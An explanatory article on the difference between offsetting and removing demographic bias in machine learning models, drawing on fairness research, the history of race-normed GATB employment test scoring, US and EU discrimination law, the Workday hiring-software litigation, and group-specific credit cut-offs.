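# Offsetting a model's bias versus removing it in machine learning fairness

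## What it means to offset a bias and what it means to remove one

A developer trains a machine learning model by fitting a function to past cases with known outcomes. The model then predicts the outcomes of new cases, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will fall ill. Fairness in machine learning is the field that studies how such predictions affect different groups of people. The groups usually differ in a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race or sex that law or ethics forbids or limits as a basis for unequal treatment.

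A model has a learned demographic bias when training has left it with a systematic error about one group or an unwanted association between a group and some trait. For example, a lender's model can underrate applicants from one group simply because its training records underrate them. Developers can offset the bias by adding a correction that moves the group's results to where they should be, or remove it by fixing whatever produced the error. Both methods can produce the same group averages, but they often affect people in the group very differently.

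### Where a bias gets in

The usual diagnosis, "biased data", is too vague to suggest a repair. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with two invented engineers. The first has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from past human ratings, and it rates women low. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes. The extra data helped the smile detector because it had too few examples of women, whereas the hiring model had learned from biased ratings, and more ratings from the same people had the same bias.

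Sampling gaps like the smile detector's are easy to find in real image collections. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard training set, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it are worse at recognising a bridegroom in a photograph from Pakistan or India.

The hiring model suffers from *label bias*, which means that the recorded outcome misstates the true one more for one group than for another. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. American police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that predicts arrest can overstate the risk that a Black defendant will offend again. Some practitioners predict arrests for violent crime instead, because they believe those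 records are closer to the truth.

Input features can be faulty as well. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit scores, estimates that the random error in a score has a standard deviation about twice as large for minority consumers as for others, and that this difference explains roughly half of the disparities in access to credit. Most of the extra error comes from the credit files rather than the scoring algorithm, so a better algorithm alone may not remove it.

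*Proxies* are features that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that tries to turn away Black applicants by scoring everyone on zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. Suppose Black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, and within each area Black and white borrowers default equally often. The scores then pass a common fairness check, since applicants with the same score default at the same rate whatever their race, but the bank still denies loans to creditworthy Black applicants.

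A bias can also form inside the model. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) found that image-recognition models amplified the gender associations in their training data, and that balancing the data did not make the predictions unbiased.

One source of bias on Suresh and Guttag's list differs from the others because it involves no error. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would reflect the world accurately, but people could still reasonably object to it. Changing that result means choosing a different target, and better data can't determine which target to choose.

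### Offsetting, removal and suppression

*Offsetting* a bias means adding an adjustment, usually by group, that makes results more equal but leaves the cause of the bias in place. Setting a separate cut-off score for each group is one example. *Removing* a bias means eliminating its cause, whether that is in the data, the labels, the features or the model's internal representations, so that no adjustment is needed. An example would be replacing the hiring model's skewed ratings with a sound measure of job performance.

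Language models require a third term, *suppression*, which means training or instructing a model so that a biased association does not show in its outputs but remains inside it. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving caste. Asked whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee, a model declines to choose and responds that caste should not matter. When the same model must fill in the caste of a person "considered pure and sacred" from a list, it picks Brahmin.

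The field has no settled vocabulary for distinguishing offsetting a bias from removing it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, one of the field's best-known papers, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) say they can adjust any trained predictor to "remove discrimination", but their method is an offset because it leaves the underlying score unchanged. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the reweighting of training examples among techniques for "removing or reducing bias", a phrase that covers both possibilities.

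Researchers do agree on how to divide methods by stage. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the usual division: pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training objective, and *post-processing* changes a trained model's scores or decisions without retraining it. The stage of an intervention does not determine whether it removes a bias or offsets it, though it is easy to read pre-processing as removal and post-processing as offsetting. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) comes close to that reading when it credits pre-processing with tackling bias "at its source".

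Reweighting is a pre-processing method that gives some training examples more influence than others until group and outcome look unrelated in the data. This may repair a skewed sample, but if the bias comes from somewhere else, the new weights only offset it before training. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) ran the reweighting tool from IBM's fairness toolkit on a German credit dataset. The groups reached parity partly because women's results went up and partly because men's went down, as happens when a bias is offset.

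Removal can also happen after training. Concept erasure edits a trained model's internal vectors so that a given attribute can no longer be read from them. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) instead measures how a trained model's predictions change when only the protected attribute changes, then estimates how much each training example contributed to that difference. The estimate combines how the model's parameters would shift without the example with how the bias would shift as the parameters do. The examples that increase the bias are the ones to unlearn.

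There is even a proof that the stage can be irrelevant. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, train a model for accuracy alone, freeze its predictions Ŷ, and then fit a correction g(X) that minimises

L(Ŷ + g(X), Ŷ) + λ · Lₐ(Ŷ + g(X))

Here L penalises moving far from the original predictions, Lₐ penalises unfairness, and λ sets the balance between them. For ordinary linear regression with a convex fairness penalty and no redundant features, correcting the model after training produces the same model as training for accuracy and fairness together. Applying a correction after training is therefore not enough to make it an offset.

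### What counts as equal

Both approaches need a measure of success, and two measures dominate. Write A for the group (0 or 1), Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the decision, with 1 as the favourable value. *Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

*Equalized odds* requires the rates to match among people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

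This equalises true positive rates (the share of eventual repayers who get the loan) when y = 1, and false positive rates (the share of eventual defaulters who get the loan) when y = 0.

A decision rule can satisfy equalized odds and still violate demographic parity when groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of each group that has the outcome. For example, a lender who could foresee every default would satisfy equalized odds, but would violate demographic parity if one group defaulted more often. Hardt and colleagues also object that a lender can meet demographic parity by accepting the qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it accepts the same share of each group.

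Neither formula specifies the level at which the groups should be equal. *Levelling down* is reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without improving the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developers can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, the only way left to close it without losing much more accuracy is to change some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits. Software that maximises accuracy subject to equality tends to level down, because changing uncertain cases in both groups reduces accuracy less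 than raising the worse-off group to the other's level.

*Overcorrection* occurs when an offset is larger than the bias it is meant to counter, so the disadvantage shifts to the other group. Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023) report what looks like an example in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*. They applied a post-processing method called reject-option classification to a model that predicts high incomes from census records. Before the correction, the disadvantaged group received favourable predictions at 0.55 times the rate of the advantaged group. Afterwards the ratio was 1.13, but its standard deviation across test runs was 0.26, so this result could be consistent with parity. The difference in true positive rates is stronger evidence of overcorrection, because it went from −0.04, almost nothing, to +0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

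### A ten-point error, corrected twice

Suppose a credit score wrongly subtracts 10 points from anyone who lives in a certain area. Half of group B lives there and nobody in group A does. The score is otherwise exactly right, and where someone lives doesn't affect whether they repay.

Half of group B lives in one area and has scores that are 10 points too low. The other half has correct scores, so the group's scores are on average 5 points too low. An analyst who sees only group averages adds 5 points to every score in B, which closes the average gap. The residents of that area still have scores that are 5 points too low, and everyone else in B now has scores that are 5 points too high.

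With a cut-off of 60, the correction plays out like this for three members of group B:

| Applicant | True score | With the penalty | With 5 points added | With the penalty deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in the area | 67 | 57, refused | 62, accepted | 67, accepted |
| Lives in the area | 62 | 52, refused | 57, refused | 62, accepted |
| Lives elsewhere | 57 | 57, refused | 62, accepted | 57, refused |

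The offset corrects the wrongful refusals of residents with true scores from 65 up to 70, like the applicant with 67. The applicant with 62 is still wrongly refused. The applicant with 57, who was correctly refused before, is now wrongly accepted, while a member of group A with the same true score is still refused. Group B's average squared error falls from 50 to 25. The average size of its errors stays at 5 points, though they are spread more evenly. No other single offset for the whole group would give a lower average on either measure.

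The offset also depends on the share of group B that lives in the area, which can change. If that share is p, the average error after adding 5 points is 5 − 10p, which is zero when p is one half. If the share rises to 80%, the group's average score is again too low, by 3 points. If it falls to 20%, the average is 3 points too high, so the offset overcorrects even though the model hasn't changed. The analyst can re-estimate the offset every year, but the errors within the group remain.

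Deleting the penalty gives every applicant the right score at any value of p. This requires the analyst to know that the penalty exists and is wrong, and that nothing else in the model can stand in for the address. If the lender deletes the address and retrains on the same biased records, the model may rebuild the penalty from the shops where people use their cards.

### Deleting the protected attribute

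People often mistake deleting the protected attribute for removing the bias. Hardt and colleagues call deletion ineffective because of "redundant encodings", meaning that a model can usually predict the attribute from other features. Deletion has a second problem, which would remain even if no other features predicted the attribute.

Suppose a short credit history predicts creditworthiness 10 points lower in group A but makes no difference in group B, perhaps because people in B tend to borrow from relatives and leave no record. A model that cannot use group membership has to learn a single effect for a short history. If equal numbers of these applicants come from each group, the best fit is the average, −5, which scores those from A 5 points too high and those from B 5 points too low. If only a tenth of them come from B, the model learns −9, which scores those from A 1 point too high and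 those from B 9 points too low. A model that can use group membership learns −10 for A and 0 for B, and scores both groups correctly.

Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias and say explicitly that making predictions without using group membership does not address it. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors widely use to diagnose diabetes. It varies in complex ways with ethnicity and gender, so one model for all patients may suit no group well even if every group is equally represented in the data.

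Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, women with a gender-neutral score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with that score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who applied the same cutoff to everyone would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

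The effect of deletion in practice seems to vary from case to case. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested it on four policy problems. Disparities shrank somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, and did not change in housing safety. In a programme on the mental health of inmates, the models became somewhat less fair on average without race as an input.

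So whether a correction uses group membership is a poor guide to whether it is an offset. The 5-point bonus and the separate credit-history effects both use group membership, but only the separate effects remove the error.

### Telling an offset from a removal

Outcome statistics alone also cannot distinguish removing a bias from offsetting it, as Hardt and colleagues proved with two constructed cases. In both, A is the group, coded as +1 or −1. In the first case, the most accurate score is A + X₂, where X₂ might be a driving record. This score contains an explicit group bonus, and satisfying equalized odds means dropping it, which leaves X₂. In the second case, the most accurate score is X₃, which might be wealth. This score has no group term, and satisfying equalized odds means adding one, which gives X₃ − A. Although the first correction removes a group term and the second adds one, the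 true outcomes, the groups, the original scores and the corrected scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only those four quantities must give the same result for both.

The simplest way to get other evidence is to split a group. In the ten-point example, dividing group B by address exposes the two 5-point errors. This works only if the analyst thinks of the right split and the subgroups are large enough. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard metrics often flag small subgroups for gaps that are essentially noise, and proposes calculating the smallest disparity that could be detected in each subgroup given its size.

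Testing a model on a different population is another way to check whether its bias was removed or only offset. An offset is estimated on one mix of people, so the gap should reopen when the mix changes, as it does when the share of B in the penalised area moves to 80%. Models also fail in new populations for unrelated reasons; for example, data from Boston may not describe Indianapolis. The sign of an offset is an error that changes with the group's internal make-up.

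For language models, it is more useful to change the context. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested seven models on the same identity groups in seven kinds of task. When the prompt asked for an open decision between groups, the models refused 16.1% of the time on average and chose the stereotypical option in 98% of their answers. When the prompt asked them to complete a sentence, refusals fell to 9.7%, and 81.5% of answers were still stereotypical. The models usually answered in both tasks, so much of the bias was visible in their answers. In a third format, which asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, stereotypical answers averaged 53.7%, close to the neutral 50%, so an auditor who used only that format would have thought the models nearly unbiased.

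The remaining option is to look inside the model. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) do this in *Beyond Demographic Parity* with Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. They then train a second model, an "inspector", to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If the contributions are independent of the group, their sum must be too, so the predictions satisfy demographic parity. The reverse does not hold. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that contributions can depend on the group but cancel in the sum, which gives perfect parity in the predictions. The offset credit score is similar on average. Group B loses points for the address and gains them back for being group B, so the group averages match, but the inspector would still predict the group better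 than chance.

Inspecting a model's internals can also mislead. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined language models after alignment, the training meant to make them follow human values. These models appeared unbiased when asked directly but showed more bias than unaligned ones in word-association tasks. In ambiguous contexts, their early layers did not represent race, which probably meant that the safety training did not take effect. Making the models represent race more strongly reduced the bias. Someone who had searched those layers for race and found none might have reported a successful removal.

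The inspector can also mislead in the opposite direction. It would flag the credit model with separate effects for each group, because a short history contributes −10 in one group and 0 in the other, even though that model scores everyone correctly. Hardt and colleagues make a related point that their two constructed cases can't be told apart, even with access to all the features, without knowing what the features mean and what causes what. For the credit score, that means finding out whether people who live in the penalised area, or who have short histories, repay their loans.

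## Employment tests scored separately by race, and the law that ended it

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, a Labor Department agency that oversees state job offices, ranked many job seekers by their scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a test of basic cognitive, motor and numerical skills. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than white applicants, so ranking by raw score would have sent few of them to employers. The agency offset the gap by scoring each group separately, until Congress outlawed the practice in 1991. The test was in effect a simple model that predicted job performance from a weighted sum, and much of the argument about it applies to post-processing today.

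### One raw score, three percentiles

Staff first turned each applicant's results into a score for each of five job families. They then converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"). A raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 83rd percentile, a Latino applicant at the 67th and a white applicant at the 45th, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*. Job offices referred people in order of percentile. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's race or the size of the adjustment.

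If the applicants resemble the sample used to build the conversion tables, the same share of every group scores above any given percentile, which is demographic parity. Adding a flat bonus to the score of each member of a group would not guarantee this. According to Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a bonus can close the gap in averages and still leave fewer people from the lower-scoring group above a high cut-off if that group's scores are less spread out.

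### Who bears a weak test's errors

The National Research Council reviewed the system in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). Its committee set out the case for adjusting scores in the chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. The committee estimated the test's average validity, its correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance, at .30. Validity was between .20 and .40 for about 90% of the jobs. A correlation of .30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings.

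The committee did not find the test biased against Black applicants in the sense testing specialists normally use. A given score predicted about the same performance in both groups, and where the predictions differed, the test slightly overrated Black workers. But its mistakes still fell unequally, as a study of 136 carpenters already on the job illustrates:

| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
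| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among carpenters who passed, 13% of the white workers and 38% of the Black workers did the job poorly, so the test seems to favor Black carpenters. But among carpenters who did the job well, the test failed 15% of the white workers and 50% of the Black workers. Among those who did it poorly, it passed 45% of the white workers and 17% of the Black workers. In today's terms, the test violates equalized odds to the disadvantage of Black carpenters. The committee noted that a test can be fair by both standards only if it predicts perfectly or if test scores and performance have the same joint distribution in every group.

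The size of the disadvantage follows from two numbers. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores, in standard deviations, and r the test's validity. If a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, their average performance differs by only r·m. Among people who would perform equally well, the average gap in test scores is

m − r·(r·m) = (1 − r²)·m

With r = .3 and m = 1, a Black applicant who would do the job as well as a white applicant scores 0.91 standard deviations lower on average. Within-group scoring adds the full m, here 1.0, so it roughly cancels the disadvantage. If r were .8, the right addition would be only 0.36, and within-group scoring would greatly overcorrect.

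The committee also estimated how much predictive accuracy employers would lose with the adjustment. Suppose a job office refers the top 20% of majority applicants. Ranking by raw score would refer about 4% of minority applicants, and within-group scoring would refer 20%. The correlation between the ranking and job performance would fall from .22 to .20, or from .23 to .18 if the test overrates Black workers. The committee considered this drop trivial for an employer who takes one candidate in three, but not for one choosing among ten or twenty candidates per opening. It recommended keeping some form of adjustment because groups that discrimination had already harmed should not be hurt most by a weak test's flaws.

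This argument justifies an offset, but the offset misses some of the people it is meant to help. Prediction errors hurt able people with low scores, whatever their race. Half of the white carpenters who failed the test were good workers, and an adjustment by race would not have helped them.

### The critics, and the option of a better test

William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, regarded within-group scoring as intentional racial discrimination that violated both the Constitution and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. His objection would apply even if the policy made the group totals fairer, since an applicant who loses a referral to someone with a lower raw score still loses it because of race.

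Other objections concern accuracy. On a test with a validity of .3, a white applicant at the 50th percentile of the "other" group had a 50% chance of being a better-than-average worker, while a Black applicant at the 50th percentile of the Black group had a 40% chance. An employer who saw identical percentiles could easily assume that the two applicants had done equally well on the test. The National Academies committee shared this worry and called it deceptive to give applicants percentiles without explaining that each group had its own scale. It proposed showing employers a within-group percentile, labelled as such, beside each applicant's estimated chance of being an above-average worker.

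The conversion tables were also flawed because the agency pooled workers from many jobs to measure the gap between groups, so the result depended partly on which jobs each group held. In the committee's hypothetical example, majority workers outscore minority workers by 6 points in each of two jobs, but the pooled gap is 7 because a larger share of minority workers hold the lower-scoring job. When the committee applied the conversion to real workers in 72 jobs, using a cutoff that accepted half of the nonminority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%. This suggests a slight overcorrection, though the score gap may be wider among applicants than among people already hired.

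As a compromise, the committee suggested referring everyone who would qualify on either the raw or the adjusted ranking. Nobody would lose a referral because of the adjustment, but white applicants would face more competition once they reached the employer.

Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also opposed the system, but he wanted the Employment Service to stop using the test for referrals altogether, because it screened out so many Black workers who had proved they could do the job.

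A more accurate test would remove part of the cause. Under the assumptions above, the groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in actual performance, and a new test would not change that. If the new test had a validity of .6 and still predicted equally well for everyone, the average gap in scores would be 0.5 (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Equally good workers from the two groups would then differ by an average of 0.32 (0.5 × (1 − 0.36)) instead of 0.91. Doubling the validity would remove about two thirds of the disadvantage without using race in the scoring. Such a test would be hard to find, since the GATB's validity reached even .40 for few of the jobs studied.

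Choosing questions with small gaps between groups is easier, but it doesn't make a test more accurate. Illinois tried this with its licensing exam for insurance agents after settling a lawsuit with the Golden Rule Insurance Company. The exam's developers had to prefer questions that at least 40% of all candidates got right and on which Black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. The gap in exam results shrank only modestly, partly because the smallest group differences occur on very easy and very hard questions, and the 40% rule excluded the hard ones. The committee expected the procedure to make tests less valid and rejected it for the GATB.

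### What section 106 forbids

Congress banned separate scoring by race with little opposition from either party. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, codified in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), forbids employers and job agencies to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers hiring, referral and promotion, and makes no exception for well-intentioned adjustments or for those that make a score more accurate. The Labor Department had already suspended within-group scoring. It kept the test, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* reported that the department no longer wanted offices to rely on the test alone and would also have them consider experience and education.

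In US hiring, the law rules out the most familiar kind of post-processing for machine learning models. Hardt and colleagues' method for reaching equalized odds sets thresholds that depend on group membership, which is very close to what the statute prohibits. An employer who argued that a model ranking résumés is not a "test" would probably still lose, because another part of the same law makes it unlawful for race or sex to be a motivating factor in any employment practice.

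The ban also applies to some methods that remove a bias. A model that learns a separate effect of some feature for each group can be more accurate, as with the short credit histories described earlier, but in hiring it would probably count as altering results by race. Legality depends on whether a person's group affects that person's score, not on whether the method offsets a bias or removes it. Section 106 applies only to employment. It does not cover housing advertisements, for example, where Meta agreed to a group-based correction in a settlement with the federal government.

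### Changing a score versus choosing another model

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for certain jobs.

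A disparate impact case can go through three stages. The applicant shows that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying a suitable alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

The third stage gives employers a reason to look for less discriminatory models. Suppose a developer trains 200 hiring models, finds 30 that are about equally accurate, and picks the one with the smallest difference between groups. The developer uses race to compare the models, but the chosen model scores every applicant by the same formula, and nobody's result changes because of their race. With group-specific cut-offs, two applicants with identical records and scores can get different decisions. The search may remove a bias, for example if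 the chosen model ignores employment gaps that had no bearing on job performance, but it may not.

The timing of the change also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Court held that before an employer discards results for this reason, it needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court still allowed employers to design a fairer test in advance. An employer therefore takes less legal risk by comparing models before anyone applies than by switching models after seeing who passed.

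### Europe's different starting point

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but it expressly allows *positive action*, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. The EU's Court of Justice has kept this exception narrow. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that gave women automatic preference over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because employers still had to assess each candidate individually and could choose the man. An EU employer may therefore be able to consider group membership when breaking a tie, while a US employer cannot. Automatic within-group scoring, which moves people past others with higher scores, would probably be unlawful in both places.

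Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that many popular fairness metrics fit poorly with EU law, which in their view aims to change unequal conditions as well as to stop new discrimination. They call a metric *bias-preserving* if a model that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it. Equalized odds is bias-preserving because it counts a model that matches every past hiring decision as error-free, however unfair those decisions were. Demographic parity is *bias-transforming* because a model that perfectly reproduces unequal outcomes can fail it. They conclude that someone who uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about people may have to justify the inequality it leaves in place.

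For the GATB, an adjustment of (1 − r²)·m shrinks toward zero as the test gets better at predicting supervisors' ratings, even if supervisors rate Black workers unfairly. The committee acknowledged that the ratings might be biased. Within-group scoring equalises referrals regardless of the ratings. At a validity of .3 the two adjustments are nearly identical, so the choice between them matters mainly for accurate models.

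The argument is more persuasive about measurement than about remedies. A gap in selection rates can be a sign of a bias that equal error rates would hide. But an employer can't tell from the gap how much of it is unfair, and *Kalanke* limits how far the employer may close it by giving preference to individual candidates.

### The law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has also deleted its guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected fewer federal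 cases and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. Section 106 also remains in force, so employers still can't adjust scores by race, even though federal agencies have stopped pursuing the disparities that might lead employers to do so.

The main private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the hiring-software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce past bias. The plaintiffs also suggest that Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race. Workday disputes the allegation about training and says its technology considers only qualifications. A model that considers only qualifications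 can still disadvantage a group, as the earlier examples of proxies show.

The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims to proceed. She accepted that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers delegate to it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In June 2026 she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. That month the court held that attorney-client privilege covers Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs lost access to it, according to the list of rulings in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Outsiders therefore can't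 use those tests to check whether Workday found a bias, or whether it offset or removed one.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse class certification and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people. Workday also contends that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software had a disparate impact on anyone.

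Developers need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, including recruitment tools, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this permission, with safeguards, to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of the changes but warned against lowering the protection of personal data.

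The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Bias Detection Loophole*, a vendor's blog post, reported that negotiators widened the permission in their provisional deal of May 2026. Parliament and the Council approved the package in June, and it took effect on July 27, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in the National Law Review. The package also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The adopted wording may not go as far as the Commission's proposal. Both versions allow developers to process someone's ethnicity to correct a model, but discrimination law still determines whether they can give that person a different cut-off.

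## Separate credit cut-offs for each group

A lender can post-process a credit score by setting a different cut-off for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose these cut-offs so that the decisions satisfy equalized odds. The lender can set them using only aggregate statistics on how scores, group membership and repayment were related in the past, but it needs each applicant's score and group to apply them.

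### The rates each group can reach

Each cut-off gives a group a false positive rate, which is the share of its defaulters who get a loan, and a true positive rate, which is the share of its repayers who get one. The group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows these rates for every cut-off, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A cut-off above everyone's score approves nobody, which is the point (0, 0). As the lender lowers the cut-off, it approves more repayers and more defaulters, until it approves everyone at (1, 1). The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the higher the curve rises above the diagonal, which represents approving people at random.

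The lender can also reach points below the curve by choosing between cut-offs at random. If it tosses a coin to decide which of two cut-offs to apply to each applicant, its rates are halfway between those of the two cut-offs. Each group's reachable points therefore fill the region between its curve and the diagonal.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender has to choose from the area where their regions overlap. At any false positive rate, the highest true positive rate it can reach for both groups is on the lower of the two curves. The lender picks the most profitable point on this boundary. The group whose curve passes through that point needs only one cut-off. The other group's curve runs above the point, so the lender has to make worse decisions about that group than it could. It does this with two cut-offs, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing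 everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random in between.

Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker standard, *equal opportunity*, which equalises only the true positive rates. People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the groups' false positive rates can differ. Meeting this standard requires one fixed cut-off per group and no randomness.

### Matching the less accurate group

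Suppose a model gives only a yes or a no. In both groups, it approves 20% of the people who would default. It approves 80% of the good borrowers in group A but only 60% in group B. B's region is then a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.2, 0.6) and (1, 1), and it lies entirely inside A's. The lender can match the groups at B's current rates only by making A's decisions worse.

Let k be the probability of keeping the model's decision for someone in A, and p the probability of approving that person automatically. To match B, the lender needs

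0.8k + p = 0.6 (good borrowers)

0.2k + p = 0.2 (defaulters)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6k = 0.4, so k = 2/3 and p = 1/15. The lender automatically refuses the remaining 4/15 of A's applicants.

Out of every 100 good borrowers in A, 20 lose the loans the model would have given them, and nobody in B gains one, which is known as levelling down. A's false positive rate stays at 20%, but some of the defaulters who get loans are different people. Of every 100 defaulters in A, the model approved 20. About 15 of those still get loans, and so do about 5 whom the model had correctly refused. Two applicants in A with identical records can also get different decisions.

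The lender could instead raise B's true positive rate to 80% by approving a random half of B's applicants regardless of what the model predicts. That would triple B's false positive rate to 60%, and equalized odds would then require the lender to approve 60% of A's defaulters as well. Equal opportunity would let the lender leave A's approvals unchanged, but it would still lend to many more people in B who default. A model that recognised good borrowers in B as well as it does in A would avoid both problems. Building one would remove the bias rather than offset it, and usually requires better data about B.

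### What the rules cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They call these FICO scores, after the scores most American lenders use. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They compared four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting.

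| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity gave non-defaulters in all four groups the same chance of qualifying and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity.

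Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores were less accurate for every minority group than for white people. The lender had to give up its extra accuracy about white applicants, as it did with group A in the example, and good borrowers in all groups found it slightly harder to get a loan.

The ranking of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because this broader measure shows the differences between the rules more clearly. About 18% of people with a score of 620 had such a default, but their chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was only about 2%. A real lender's costs would depend on its own loans.

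### How lenders and applicants might respond

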